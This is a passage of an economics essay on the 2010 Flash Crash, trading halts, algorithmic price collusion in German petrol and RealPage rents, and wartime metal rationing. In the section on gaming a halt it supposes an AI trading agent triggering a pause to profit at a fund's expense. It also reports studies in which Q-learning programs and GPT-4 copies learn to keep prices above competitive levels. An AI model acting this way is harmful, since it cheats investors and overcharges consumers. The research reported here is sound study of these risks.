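In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues help explain why the fast firms could not stop the fall. They examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts and identified the 16 most active that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. These 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while investors reducing their holdings wanted to sell at least 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs wanted to buy. As prices fell, the fast firms did not significantly change their usual pattern of trading a great deal while taking on little risk, which was enough on a normal day. In an earlier version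 of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made prices swing more.

Many individual shares collapsed after the futures had started to recover. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after extreme price moves so that staff could check for faulty data or bad news. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Firms that had to quote a price at all times had posted placeholder bids as low as a cent, and automatic sell orders were now filled at those prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

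That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold for $17 did not. Traders did not know during the crash where this cutoff would fall, which gave them another reason to stay out of the market. A firm that bought one share cheaply and sold a similar one to offset the risk could have one trade cancelled and still be bound by the other.

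### Disputes about the cause

The official report did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This defence is weak because most of that trading took place at other times, and much of it came from firms that held contracts for seconds. The company's better argument is that the market later absorbed the rest of its order without trouble.

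In April 2015 the American government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with helping to cause the crash, as Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) reported. To make other traders think many people wanted to sell, he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Sarao, who worked from his parents' home, pleaded guilty the following year, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016).

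Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined all the orders in the market, including those that never led to a trade, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. Their simulation produced a crash from the large sale and the thin market alone. They concede that nobody can rule out that some firm's program reacted to distant orders, since researchers can't see the code that firms were running.

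Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, put more emphasis on the links between markets. American shares trade on many venues, and some firms keep prices similar across them by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. When those firms stop, a large seller on one venue can reach only the buyers there. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports in an article about the research that prices had drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first also crashed first. Late data may have contributed. ForexLive (2010) reports that New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or more, long enough that traders could not trust a price difference between venues.

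These accounts mostly fit together, except for the claim about Sarao. The sale explains where the selling pressure came from, and the broken links and late data help explain why there were so few buyers. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) likewise concluded that "there was no one culprit."

It is less certain that the halt ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that an important feed of share trades had been falling further and further behind. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds, at which point the trades began to appear with a label marking them as late. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The halt may also have given the data time to catch up, in which case both the halt and the labels mattered.

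### Halts since 2010

After the crash of 1987, American exchanges agreed on market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. None tripped on 6 May. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading.

On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. An advisory committee recommended extending the pauses to nearly all listed shares and funds, according to WatersTechnology's *13 Steps to Avoid the Next Flash Crash*. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced these pauses with moving price limits. Most large shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have fallen to a cent in three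 minutes. The exchanges also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes. Another halt follows at 13%, and the market closes for the day at 20%.

The limits worked badly on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. The SEC later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and trading firms keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying one and selling the other. The pauses interrupted this damping loop. With only some of the shares paused, the firms could not tell what the basket was worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

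China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell 7% on the first day. On 7 January it had fallen 5% by 9:42 in the morning. Trading resumed at 9:57, and about two minutes later the fall reached 7%, closing the market after roughly a quarter of an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the system that evening, and the market rose the next day. But the index ended January about a fifth lower, so the circuit breaker probably made two bad days worse without causing the underlying decline.

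Someone who needs cash today and sees the market down 6% has a strong reason to sell before trading halts at 7%. That selling brings the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues modelled this effect for investors who have borrowed to buy shares. These investors can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their debt beforehand, and the price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold. They have much less reason to rush if trading pauses for 15 minutes and the market can then fall another six percentage points before the next halt than if it closes until the next day.

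Evidence on whether price limits and trading pauses calm markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices on the Taiwan exchange accelerated clearly as they neared the upper daily limit, but only weakly near the lower one, where panic selling would be expected to appear. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the American pauses introduced after 2010. They found that traders changed their behaviour in anticipation of a pause, and that pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price. But prices were more volatile and trading was more expensive afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market in the usual sense.

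The market-wide breaker stopped American trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had helped, but its members had an interest in defending their own system. Four halts in two weeks are too few to show whether traders rushed to sell before them.

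### Who buys when trading resumes

A five-second pause was enough in 2010 because people and firms with money were ready to buy. There was no bad news to justify the sudden drop, and according to the science magazine Nautilus, firms began to see the low price as an opportunity after the pause. A halt gives such buyers time to check their data, decide what they will pay and place an order before the price moves again, but it doesn't give them money or a reason to buy.

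Chinese investors had a good reason to delay buying in January 2016. A temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January, so anyone buying on the 7th could expect a wave of selling the next day. In March 2020, investors had to reconsider what companies were worth with much of the world closed, and a 15-minute halt was too short for that. American shares stopped falling only after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary and Congress was close to agreeing a $2 trillion rescue.

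AI trading agents could make it easier or harder to find buyers. An agent can study a price drop in seconds, and a well-funded one that judges the fall a mistake could buy before most people have read the news. But if many firms rely on the same model, a halt will give all their agents time to reach the same conclusion. People may also hesitate to buy, as Brunnermeier argues that under asymmetric understanding, human traders will not trade against a price move they can't explain.

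### Gaming a halt

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, but thinks AI traders could exploit them. These traders could strengthen the rush towards the threshold for a halt, set off a halt to trap rivals, or take positions that profit from the auction when trading resumes.

Suppose a small company's shares trade at $9.10 and trading will pause if the price falls to $9. A fund has to sell 100,000 shares within minutes to meet a demand for cash. An AI agent that has worked this out sells a few thousand shares, the price falls to $9 and stays there, and trading stops. The fund then has to accept the price set in the reopening auction, where the agent has bid $8.50. A human trader who planned this would risk prosecution for market manipulation. Prosecutors usually have to show intent, which is harder if an agent found the tactic by trial and error without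 being told to look for it. Brunnermeier gives no case of an AI system doing this, so for now the argument shows only that halt rules could be exploited.

Exchanges can make the rule less predictable. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt market, does not publish the exact price ranges that trigger its pauses, and it ends the auctions that follow at a random moment. An agent could estimate the hidden ranges from past pauses, but it couldn't predict when an auction would end. Honest investors can't predict this either, but it does them little harm because the auction lasts a few minutes.

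Brunnermeier's larger proposal is a separate market for slow, simple orders that people could run themselves. If automated trading failed, regulators could let essential business move there. Trading would cost more on ordinary days, because buyers and sellers would be split between two markets, but people would keep the skill of running one. The 2010 crash shows that this fallback would have to be large. Some firms went back to trading by hand that afternoon, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and their staff could handle only a fraction of the shares the firms normally traded.

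### Slower loops

The Chicago halt worked at machine speed because people had written the rule beforehand. The human response to the crash took much longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on 30 September, and their advisory committee made recommendations in February 2011. The new price limits arrived almost three years after the crash. A court sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020.

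These delays did little harm, because the crash was over and the regulators were preparing for the next one. A slow response is more dangerous when the problem is still growing. Suppose a legislature acts once a year on the previous year's figures. If the error grows by 20% a year, the legislature can eliminate it by correcting anything between 20% and 100% of the error shown in those figures. If AI agents speed up the process so that the error doubles each year, no fixed fraction works, so the error can escape control even though it is growing far more slowly than a flash crash.

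A long delay also makes authorities more likely to overcorrect. The Federal Reserve reversed course repeatedly in 1980, much like the reservoir keeper working from old readings, although credit controls and politics also contributed to its reversals.

Legislatures can shorten the delay by passing rules that act without a new vote. Under unemployment insurance laws passed decades ago, for example, total payments rise as soon as people lose their jobs. A tax on automated trading or a subsidy for hiring people could likewise change when an economic measure crossed a threshold. However, AI agents could learn to keep the measure just short of the threshold, and a badly designed rule would keep operating. Chinese regulators dropped their circuit breaker after four trading days, but a legislature would probably need much longer to repeal a law.

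## Pricing algorithms in petrol and rental housing

Everyone can see a share price crash within minutes, but it may take years to show that pricing software has gradually raised petrol prices or rents. Many German petrol stations and American landlords have adopted such software, and in the American case regulators, courts and legislatures have since tried to correct the result.

Sellers who agree on a high price break the law in most countries. But sellers can keep prices high without agreeing, if each expects the others to answer any price cut with one of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal. People find it hard to sustain. In laboratory experiments it is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although some newer experiments found more of it.

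### How programs learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple software could learn tacit collusion by trial and error. Two programs each sold a product that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have brought both prices to about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices, based only on the two prices from the previous period. The programs could not communicate, and they had no information about how customers behaved and no instruction to cooperate.

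They used a method called Q-learning, which amounts to filling in a table. The table has a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices in the last period and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit the program can expect if it charges that price in that situation. After every period the program updates one cell:

new Q = (1 − α)·old Q + α·(profit now + δ·best Q in the next row)

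where α is the weight on new experience and δ is how much a profit is worth if it comes one period later. The program starts by picking prices at random, then increasingly picks the price with the highest Q.

The last term can make a high price stable. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and a program's estimate for undercutting its rival is 100. It undercuts and earns 8, which is more than usual. But the rival now charges a low price too, and the best Q in the new row is only 90. The estimate for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90), or about 99. After many such updates, it falls below the estimate for leaving the price alone. Meanwhile the rival has learned that a low price is its most profitable response to being undercut. The two programs have created a threat against undercutting that nobody programmed, because each learned what was profitable given the other's habits.

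In the main experiment, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to 1.54. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

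The programs charged close to the competitive price when they had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits, which suggests that their high prices came from collusion rather than an inability to compete. They were also better than people at colluding in larger groups, earning 64% of the extra profit with three sellers and 56% with four.

The programs learned very slowly, however. In one typical set-up they needed 850,000 periods to stabilise, or about eight years for a petrol station that changes its price every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. Still, the slow learning was a good reason to doubt that the result would matter in practice.

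### Language models and trading programs

Language models remove most of that doubt because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in much the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its competitor was also a machine. The copies consistently set prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report the same result for the much more capable GPT-5.2 in the August 2026 version of the paper.

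How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on harmless-looking wording in the model's instructions. One set of instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. Another encouraged it to experiment and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. With the first set, profits came close to those of a monopolist, and prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

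Fish and colleagues also tested why the models kept prices up. They rewound the simulation to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices than before. The aim of avoiding a price war was therefore at least part of the reason prices stayed high, as it might be for a human manager.

Trading programs can reach a similar result in a different way. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) in which a few programs have private information about what an asset is worth. If one of them trades heavily, the price moves and reveals the information, so all of them earn more if they all trade cautiously. The programs learned to trade cautiously even though they could not observe each other's trades. One reason was a flaw in how they learned. A program that tries a large trade just as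 random events move the price against it gives large trades a low score and stops trying them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. When every program has the same flaw, they all trade cautiously and other investors get worse prices.

This makes collusion harder to police, because a regulator who looked for threats and retaliation in such a market might find neither. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin (2023) suggesting that forcing programs to experiment more could remedy this kind of learning failure. In Abada and Lambin's simulations, this brought prices closer to the competitive level.

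### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to a public database, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The database also lets pricing software follow every competitor in real time, which affects how much a station gains by cutting its price.

Software that quickly matches a rival's price cuts can leave petrol stations with little reason to make them. If two stations on the same road both buy petrol at €1.50 a litre, sell it at €1.70 and sell 1,000 litres a day, each earns €200 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.68 and sells 1,800 litres a day, it earns €324. If the other takes a day to match the cut, the first has gained €124. After that, both sell 1,000 litres a day at the lower price and earn €20 a day less than before, so the cut pays off unless the lower price lasts more than six days. If the other station's software matches the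 cut after five minutes, the first has gained only 43 cents, and about half an hour at the lower price would cancel that.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), is the first study of what happened when such software spread through a real market. Stations do not announce that they have adopted it, so the economists inferred adoption from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary with the same title that the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to the weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

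Stations that expected higher profits anyway might have been more likely to buy the software. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to indicate whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. That encouragement should have little to do with conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the price and the cost of fuel, by about 15%.

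Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor. If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. Stations in these areas also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price rise. This is what one would expect if the software had weakened competition.

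If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. Most drivers wouldn't notice that among the usual swings in petrol prices, but it adds up to a lot of money across a country.

The evidence is good but indirect. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which stations used which software, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms. The estimates have also changed since a 2020 version of the study, in which Assad reported that margins rose by 9% overall and by 28% where two competing stations both adopted the software.

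*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses exact records of which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithm and when. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower than before, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon rush. This weakens the claim that AI pricing always raises prices, but it doesn't contradict the German finding. Because so few Swedish stations used AI, most of those that did presumably competed with stations that didn't, and in Germany margins did not rise in small markets where only some stations adopted AI pricing.

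### RealPage's rent software

Many American landlords bought their pricing software from the same supplier, the Texas company RealPage, so they did not need to wait for the software to learn how competitors react. It recommends a rent for each vacant flat. According to the Justice Department, the software relied on private information that competing landlords had shared with RealPage.

Advertised rents can differ from what tenants pay. If a flat is advertised at $2,000 a month but the landlord offers a free month on a one-year lease, the tenant pays an average of $1,833, and a competitor who sees only the advertisement doesn't know that. Landlords using RealPage's software sent it their actual rents, lease terms and occupancy. The software combined these with data from other buildings nearby and recommended a new price each day, which a manager could accept or override. Some landlords let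 the software accept its own recommendations automatically.

The Justice Department also objected to features that limited how far recommended rents could fall or that kept competitors' rents in line. RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed sensitive information. Clark and Ershov compare this kind of arrangement to a wheel, with the software company at the hub and the landlords at the ends of the spokes. The landlords never have to speak to each other because the software company deals with all of them.

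Estimates of the effect on rents vary. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in buildings that adopted pricing software rose faster than in other buildings when demand was strong and fell faster when it was weak. Good management could explain that pattern, but the rents were closer to what landlords would be expected to charge if they coordinated than if they competed. Calder-Wang and Kim put the cost to tenants at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats. In December 2024 President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at $70 a month per flat, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what landlords would have charged without the software, which nobody can observe.

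RealPage denies that it raised rents unlawfully. It blames high rents on a shortage of housing, and says that customers reject many of its recommendations and that its use of aggregated, anonymous data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. The shortage is real and probably adds far more than $25 a month to American rents. But it does not explain why landlords using the same software would set rents as if they were coordinating. And the software can raise average rents even if landlords reject some of its recommendations.

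### Lawsuits and settlements

The news organisation ProPublica drew attention to the software in October 2022, and tenants began suing within days. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, and the following January they added six large landlords. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the federal case relied on Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolisation.

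RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software may no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old, and may not use it to model how rents differ between areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government with its case against landlords. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

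Critics thought the RealPage deal was too weak. Lee Hepner, a lawyer quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" In May 2026 the government was still defending the deal in court against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

Tenants have had more success getting money, though not yet from RealPage. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with dozens of landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlords deny wrongdoing. The settlements cover rents paid between October 2018 and November 2025, and tenants have until 29 January 2027 to claim, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental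 Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that tenants overpaid by about $1.3 billion a year, so the fund would cover less than four months of overpayments from a seven-year period. The comparison is a little unfair, because the settling landlords own only some of the flats and might have won at trial. Even so, a landlord who expected to repay such a small share of the gain would have had little financial reason to stop.

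Other cases continue. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the March 2027 date for its jury trial.

### State and city laws

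Some legislators acted without waiting for the courts. In 2024 San Francisco became the first American city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data. Philadelphia passed a similar ban later that year, and Minneapolis did so in March 2025. New York State went further. Its law, which took effect in December 2025, prohibits software that uses data on rents from several landlords to recommend what to charge, even if the data are public. RealPage sued, arguing that the Constitution protects its recommendations as speech. It had already made that argument against a ban in Berkeley, California.

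A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Plaintiffs usually still have to show an agreement, but they need less evidence to start a case. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

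The bans and settlements show that authorities can change what the software does, but there is little evidence yet on whether they have lowered rents. Builders completed more flats in 2024 than in any year since the 1970s, and rents fell sharply in places such as Austin, Texas, that had no ban. RealPage had also changed some of its products before it settled, so researchers can't simply compare rents before and after a single date. A convincing study would need to compare buildings that lost the software with similar ones nearby that never had it.

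### How long correction took

German petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017. The first good evidence of its effects came in 2020, and the study was published in 2024. As of 2026, the study has not led to any case against the software's suppliers or users.

Landlords had used RealPage's products for well over a decade before anyone sued. Even counting only from October 2018, the start of the period covered by the tenants' claims, it took four years for the practice to attract wide attention, six for the federal government to sue, seven for RealPage to settle, and eight for a court to approve compensation. If the harm stays about the same size each year, an eight-year delay costs tenants eight times the annual overcharge. As the previous section's calculations show, a harm that keeps growing may be impossible to correct by then.

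Pricing technology also changes faster than researchers can gather field evidence about it. Fish and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, and their first results appeared seven months later, in January 2024. All the field evidence took much longer because researchers had to wait for a market to change, whereas Fish and colleagues could run the market themselves. A competition authority could run the same kind of test before a product went on sale, if it had access to the product.

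### Collusion without an agreement

American courts can punish landlords who agree to share private data through a common supplier. It is much less clear what courts could do about Calvano's programs, which involved no agreement. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries a firm doesn't break competition law by deciding on its own to use pricing software. Authorities have traditionally looked for communication between competitors because high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Petrol may also be expensive because a refinery has closed.

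Hotel guests in Las Vegas accused hotels of using the same pricing software to keep room rates high. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the remaining claim in 2025. If competitors only have to avoid pooling private data, software that tracks public prices remains legal.

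Limits on shared data, like those in the RealPage settlement, are fairly easy to enforce, because a monitor can inspect what goes into the software. But it is unclear which data count as private. In a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) specified that information does not count as non-public merely because it requires a paid subscription. A data company might therefore sell some of what landlords used to share, as long as anyone could buy it. Such limits would also do nothing about petrol pricing in Germany, where the government publishes the prices.

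Holding firms liable for high prices would avoid the need to prove an agreement, but courts would then have to decide what the competitive price was. Economists studying German petrol stations needed several years of data from thousands of stations to estimate this, and their estimate changed between versions of their paper. A landlord could also be punished for high rents caused by a housing shortage.

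Clark and Ershov discuss examining the software's behaviour instead of the final price. A regulator could run the software in a simulated market, cut a competitor's price, and see whether the program retaliates to keep prices high. They argue that an algorithm's pricing rule, unlike a manager's, is written in its code. This is true of simple programs, but a language model's rule is spread across its parameters and can change when a phrase in its instructions changes. Testing would still work for language models, as the experiments by Fish and colleagues show, but the regulator would have to test each firm's instructions as well as the model. It would also have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, since petrol stations that aren't colluding also match price cuts.

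Firms could still be responsible for what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will be enough for agents that act quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. The paper calls for new legal and technical systems that make agents visible and hold someone liable for them. Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms might have to prove that their software had not contributed to an infringement, which would give them a reason to test the software before using it.

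Bans on particular tools, such as New York's, are the bluntest option. Prosecutors only have to show that the landlord used the prohibited kind of software, but landlords lose the tool's legitimate uses, such as cutting rents quickly when flats stand empty. Landlords could also replace the banned tool with a language model that reads public listings and recommends a rent for just one landlord. If many landlords did so, rents might end up just as high, and there would be no shared product to ban.

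The petrol example suggests another blunt rule, which is to limit how often the software can change prices. If both stations could change their prices only once a day, at the same moment, undercutting would be more profitable, because a station that cut its price would keep the whole €124 before its competitor could respond. A regulator could enforce the rule without proving intent or seeing the code, and could check compliance from the public price database. However, stations would be slower to pass on a fall in the oil price, and the rule might not be enough for language models, which raised prices in Fish's experiment even though each had to wait a full period to respond.

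All these remedies concern sellers, but buyers' agents may add to the problem. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests enforced rules among AI sellers, cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI agents. An agent like Nadia's could then overpay even if no sellers colluded.

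## Rationing key materials in the American war economy

The authorities in the earlier sections mostly left decisions to buyers and sellers, and changed the prices or rules they faced. During the Second World War the American government went further and decided which factories would get steel, copper and aluminium. An authority with this power doesn't need to predict how a firm, or a firm's AI agent, will respond to an interest rate, because a factory that needs these metals can't produce without them, whatever its managers want.

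The conversion to war production was large and fast. Barely 5% of America's defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942. Munitions production, measured at 1943 prices, rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, according to the official figures in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). According to Field, mobilisation peaked in November 1943, and about 40% of manufacturing went into munitions in 1944.

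### When every order came first

At first the government tried to direct materials by ranking orders. Officials gave each military contract a rating, with A-1 at the top, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated orders before lower ones. But officials gave up nothing by awarding an A-1, and they avoided blame if the work was late. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could also rate the orders they placed with suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 too. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones, up to AAA.

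If a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a week and 20 tons of its orders have the top rating, those customers get their steel on time. If 150 tons have the top rating, the mill can't tell from the ratings which 50 tons matter least, so it might as well fill the orders by date. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war effort, describes the same problem with parts. The Navy might get electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed urgently.

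Priority ratings can work well if few orders have them. GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, found that defence contractors with priority ratings suffered less than other firms during the shortages of 1973 and early 1974.

In 1942 the armed services ordered too much. In January the new War Production Board (WPB) put their programmes for the year at about $60 billion, but it thought the economy could produce only about $40 billion. Factories took on work they could not finish, and that summer and autumn scores of production lines closed briefly because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while other builders needed it for escort ships to fight submarines. Under pressure from the WPB, the Army cut its 1942 programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, and it received roughly that amount.

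The WPB also tried to decide how much material each factory should receive. About 10,000 large contractors had to report their orders and stocks, and the board was supposed to work out an allowance for each, but it never had enough staff. Time magazine wrote that the scheme had strangled itself in red tape.

### Dividing up the metal

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the WPB, replaced this scheme with the Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942 and made compulsory in July 1943. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so officials expected that limiting them would also limit demand for labour, machinery and everything else.

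Each agency that needed war goods first converted its plans for tanks or ships into tons of each metal and sent the WPB a claim. These agencies included the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built cargo ships. Their number grew from seven to fourteen by the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The WPB compared the claims with the amount it expected mills to produce, cut them, and gave each agency a fixed quantity. The agency then had to shrink its plans to fit.

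Next, the agency divided its metal among its prime contractors. A tank factory might receive an allotment of 2,000 tons of steel for October, along with an allotment number to quote when ordering. If it needed 1,500 tons for hulls, it could pass the other 500 tons of its allotment to the firm that made its axles, which quoted the same number when it ordered from a mill. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the WPB. Makers of common goods such as bolts, which went to many customers, got their allotments directly from the board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

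A fixed quantity of material forced officials to choose between uses, which a rating could not do. A general who gave more steel to tanks had less for trucks. *Controlled Materials Plan*, the board's own description, said that accounts would stop any agency from overdrawing its allotment. The board also had far fewer decisions to make, because it no longer had to know what every factory needed.

The WPB still had to know what the agencies needed, and they exaggerated. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million tons of ordinary steel, when the WPB expected a supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted them about 16.7 million, possibly to keep the mills under pressure. The office that distributed aluminium to aircraft factories overstated its needs, then failed to cut its production plans when it got less than it requested. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an account that calls this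 a "double set of books." The WPB needed two quarters to bring the office's claims into line with production.

Meanwhile, the shortage shifted from materials to parts. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed but no valves or motors. In February 1943 the War Production Board began to control delivery schedules for critical parts as well. For some programmes it tried to trace every part through the whole chain of suppliers, but it gave up this method a year later because the paperwork took too much time.

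### Controls, profits and public money

Eliot Janeway claimed in his 1951 history of the mobilisation that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and many later historians agreed. The annual figures seem to support this, since munitions production rose by 78% between 1942, before the plan, and 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly munitions production instead. It had already reached 86% of its wartime maximum by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. They tested for changes in its growth rate and found that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. Of the separate categories, such as ships, guns and aircraft, only ammunition showed a speed-up in growth between those dates. The metals also seem to have been fairly plentiful by late 1943. In the last quarter of that year, agencies gave their contractors only 88%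 of the aluminium that the WPB expected to be available, so some of the ration tickets were worth little.

This is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the boom, but weaker evidence against controls in general, because the ban on civilian cars and the cuts to impossible military programmes both came before the plan, while production was rising quickly.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff instead compare the mobilisation to the Californian gold rush of 1849, because firms and workers hurried to earn the generous prices the government offered. Company profits after tax rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main American aluminium producer, had been slow to expand before the war, but it tripled production between 1941 and 1943 once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk.

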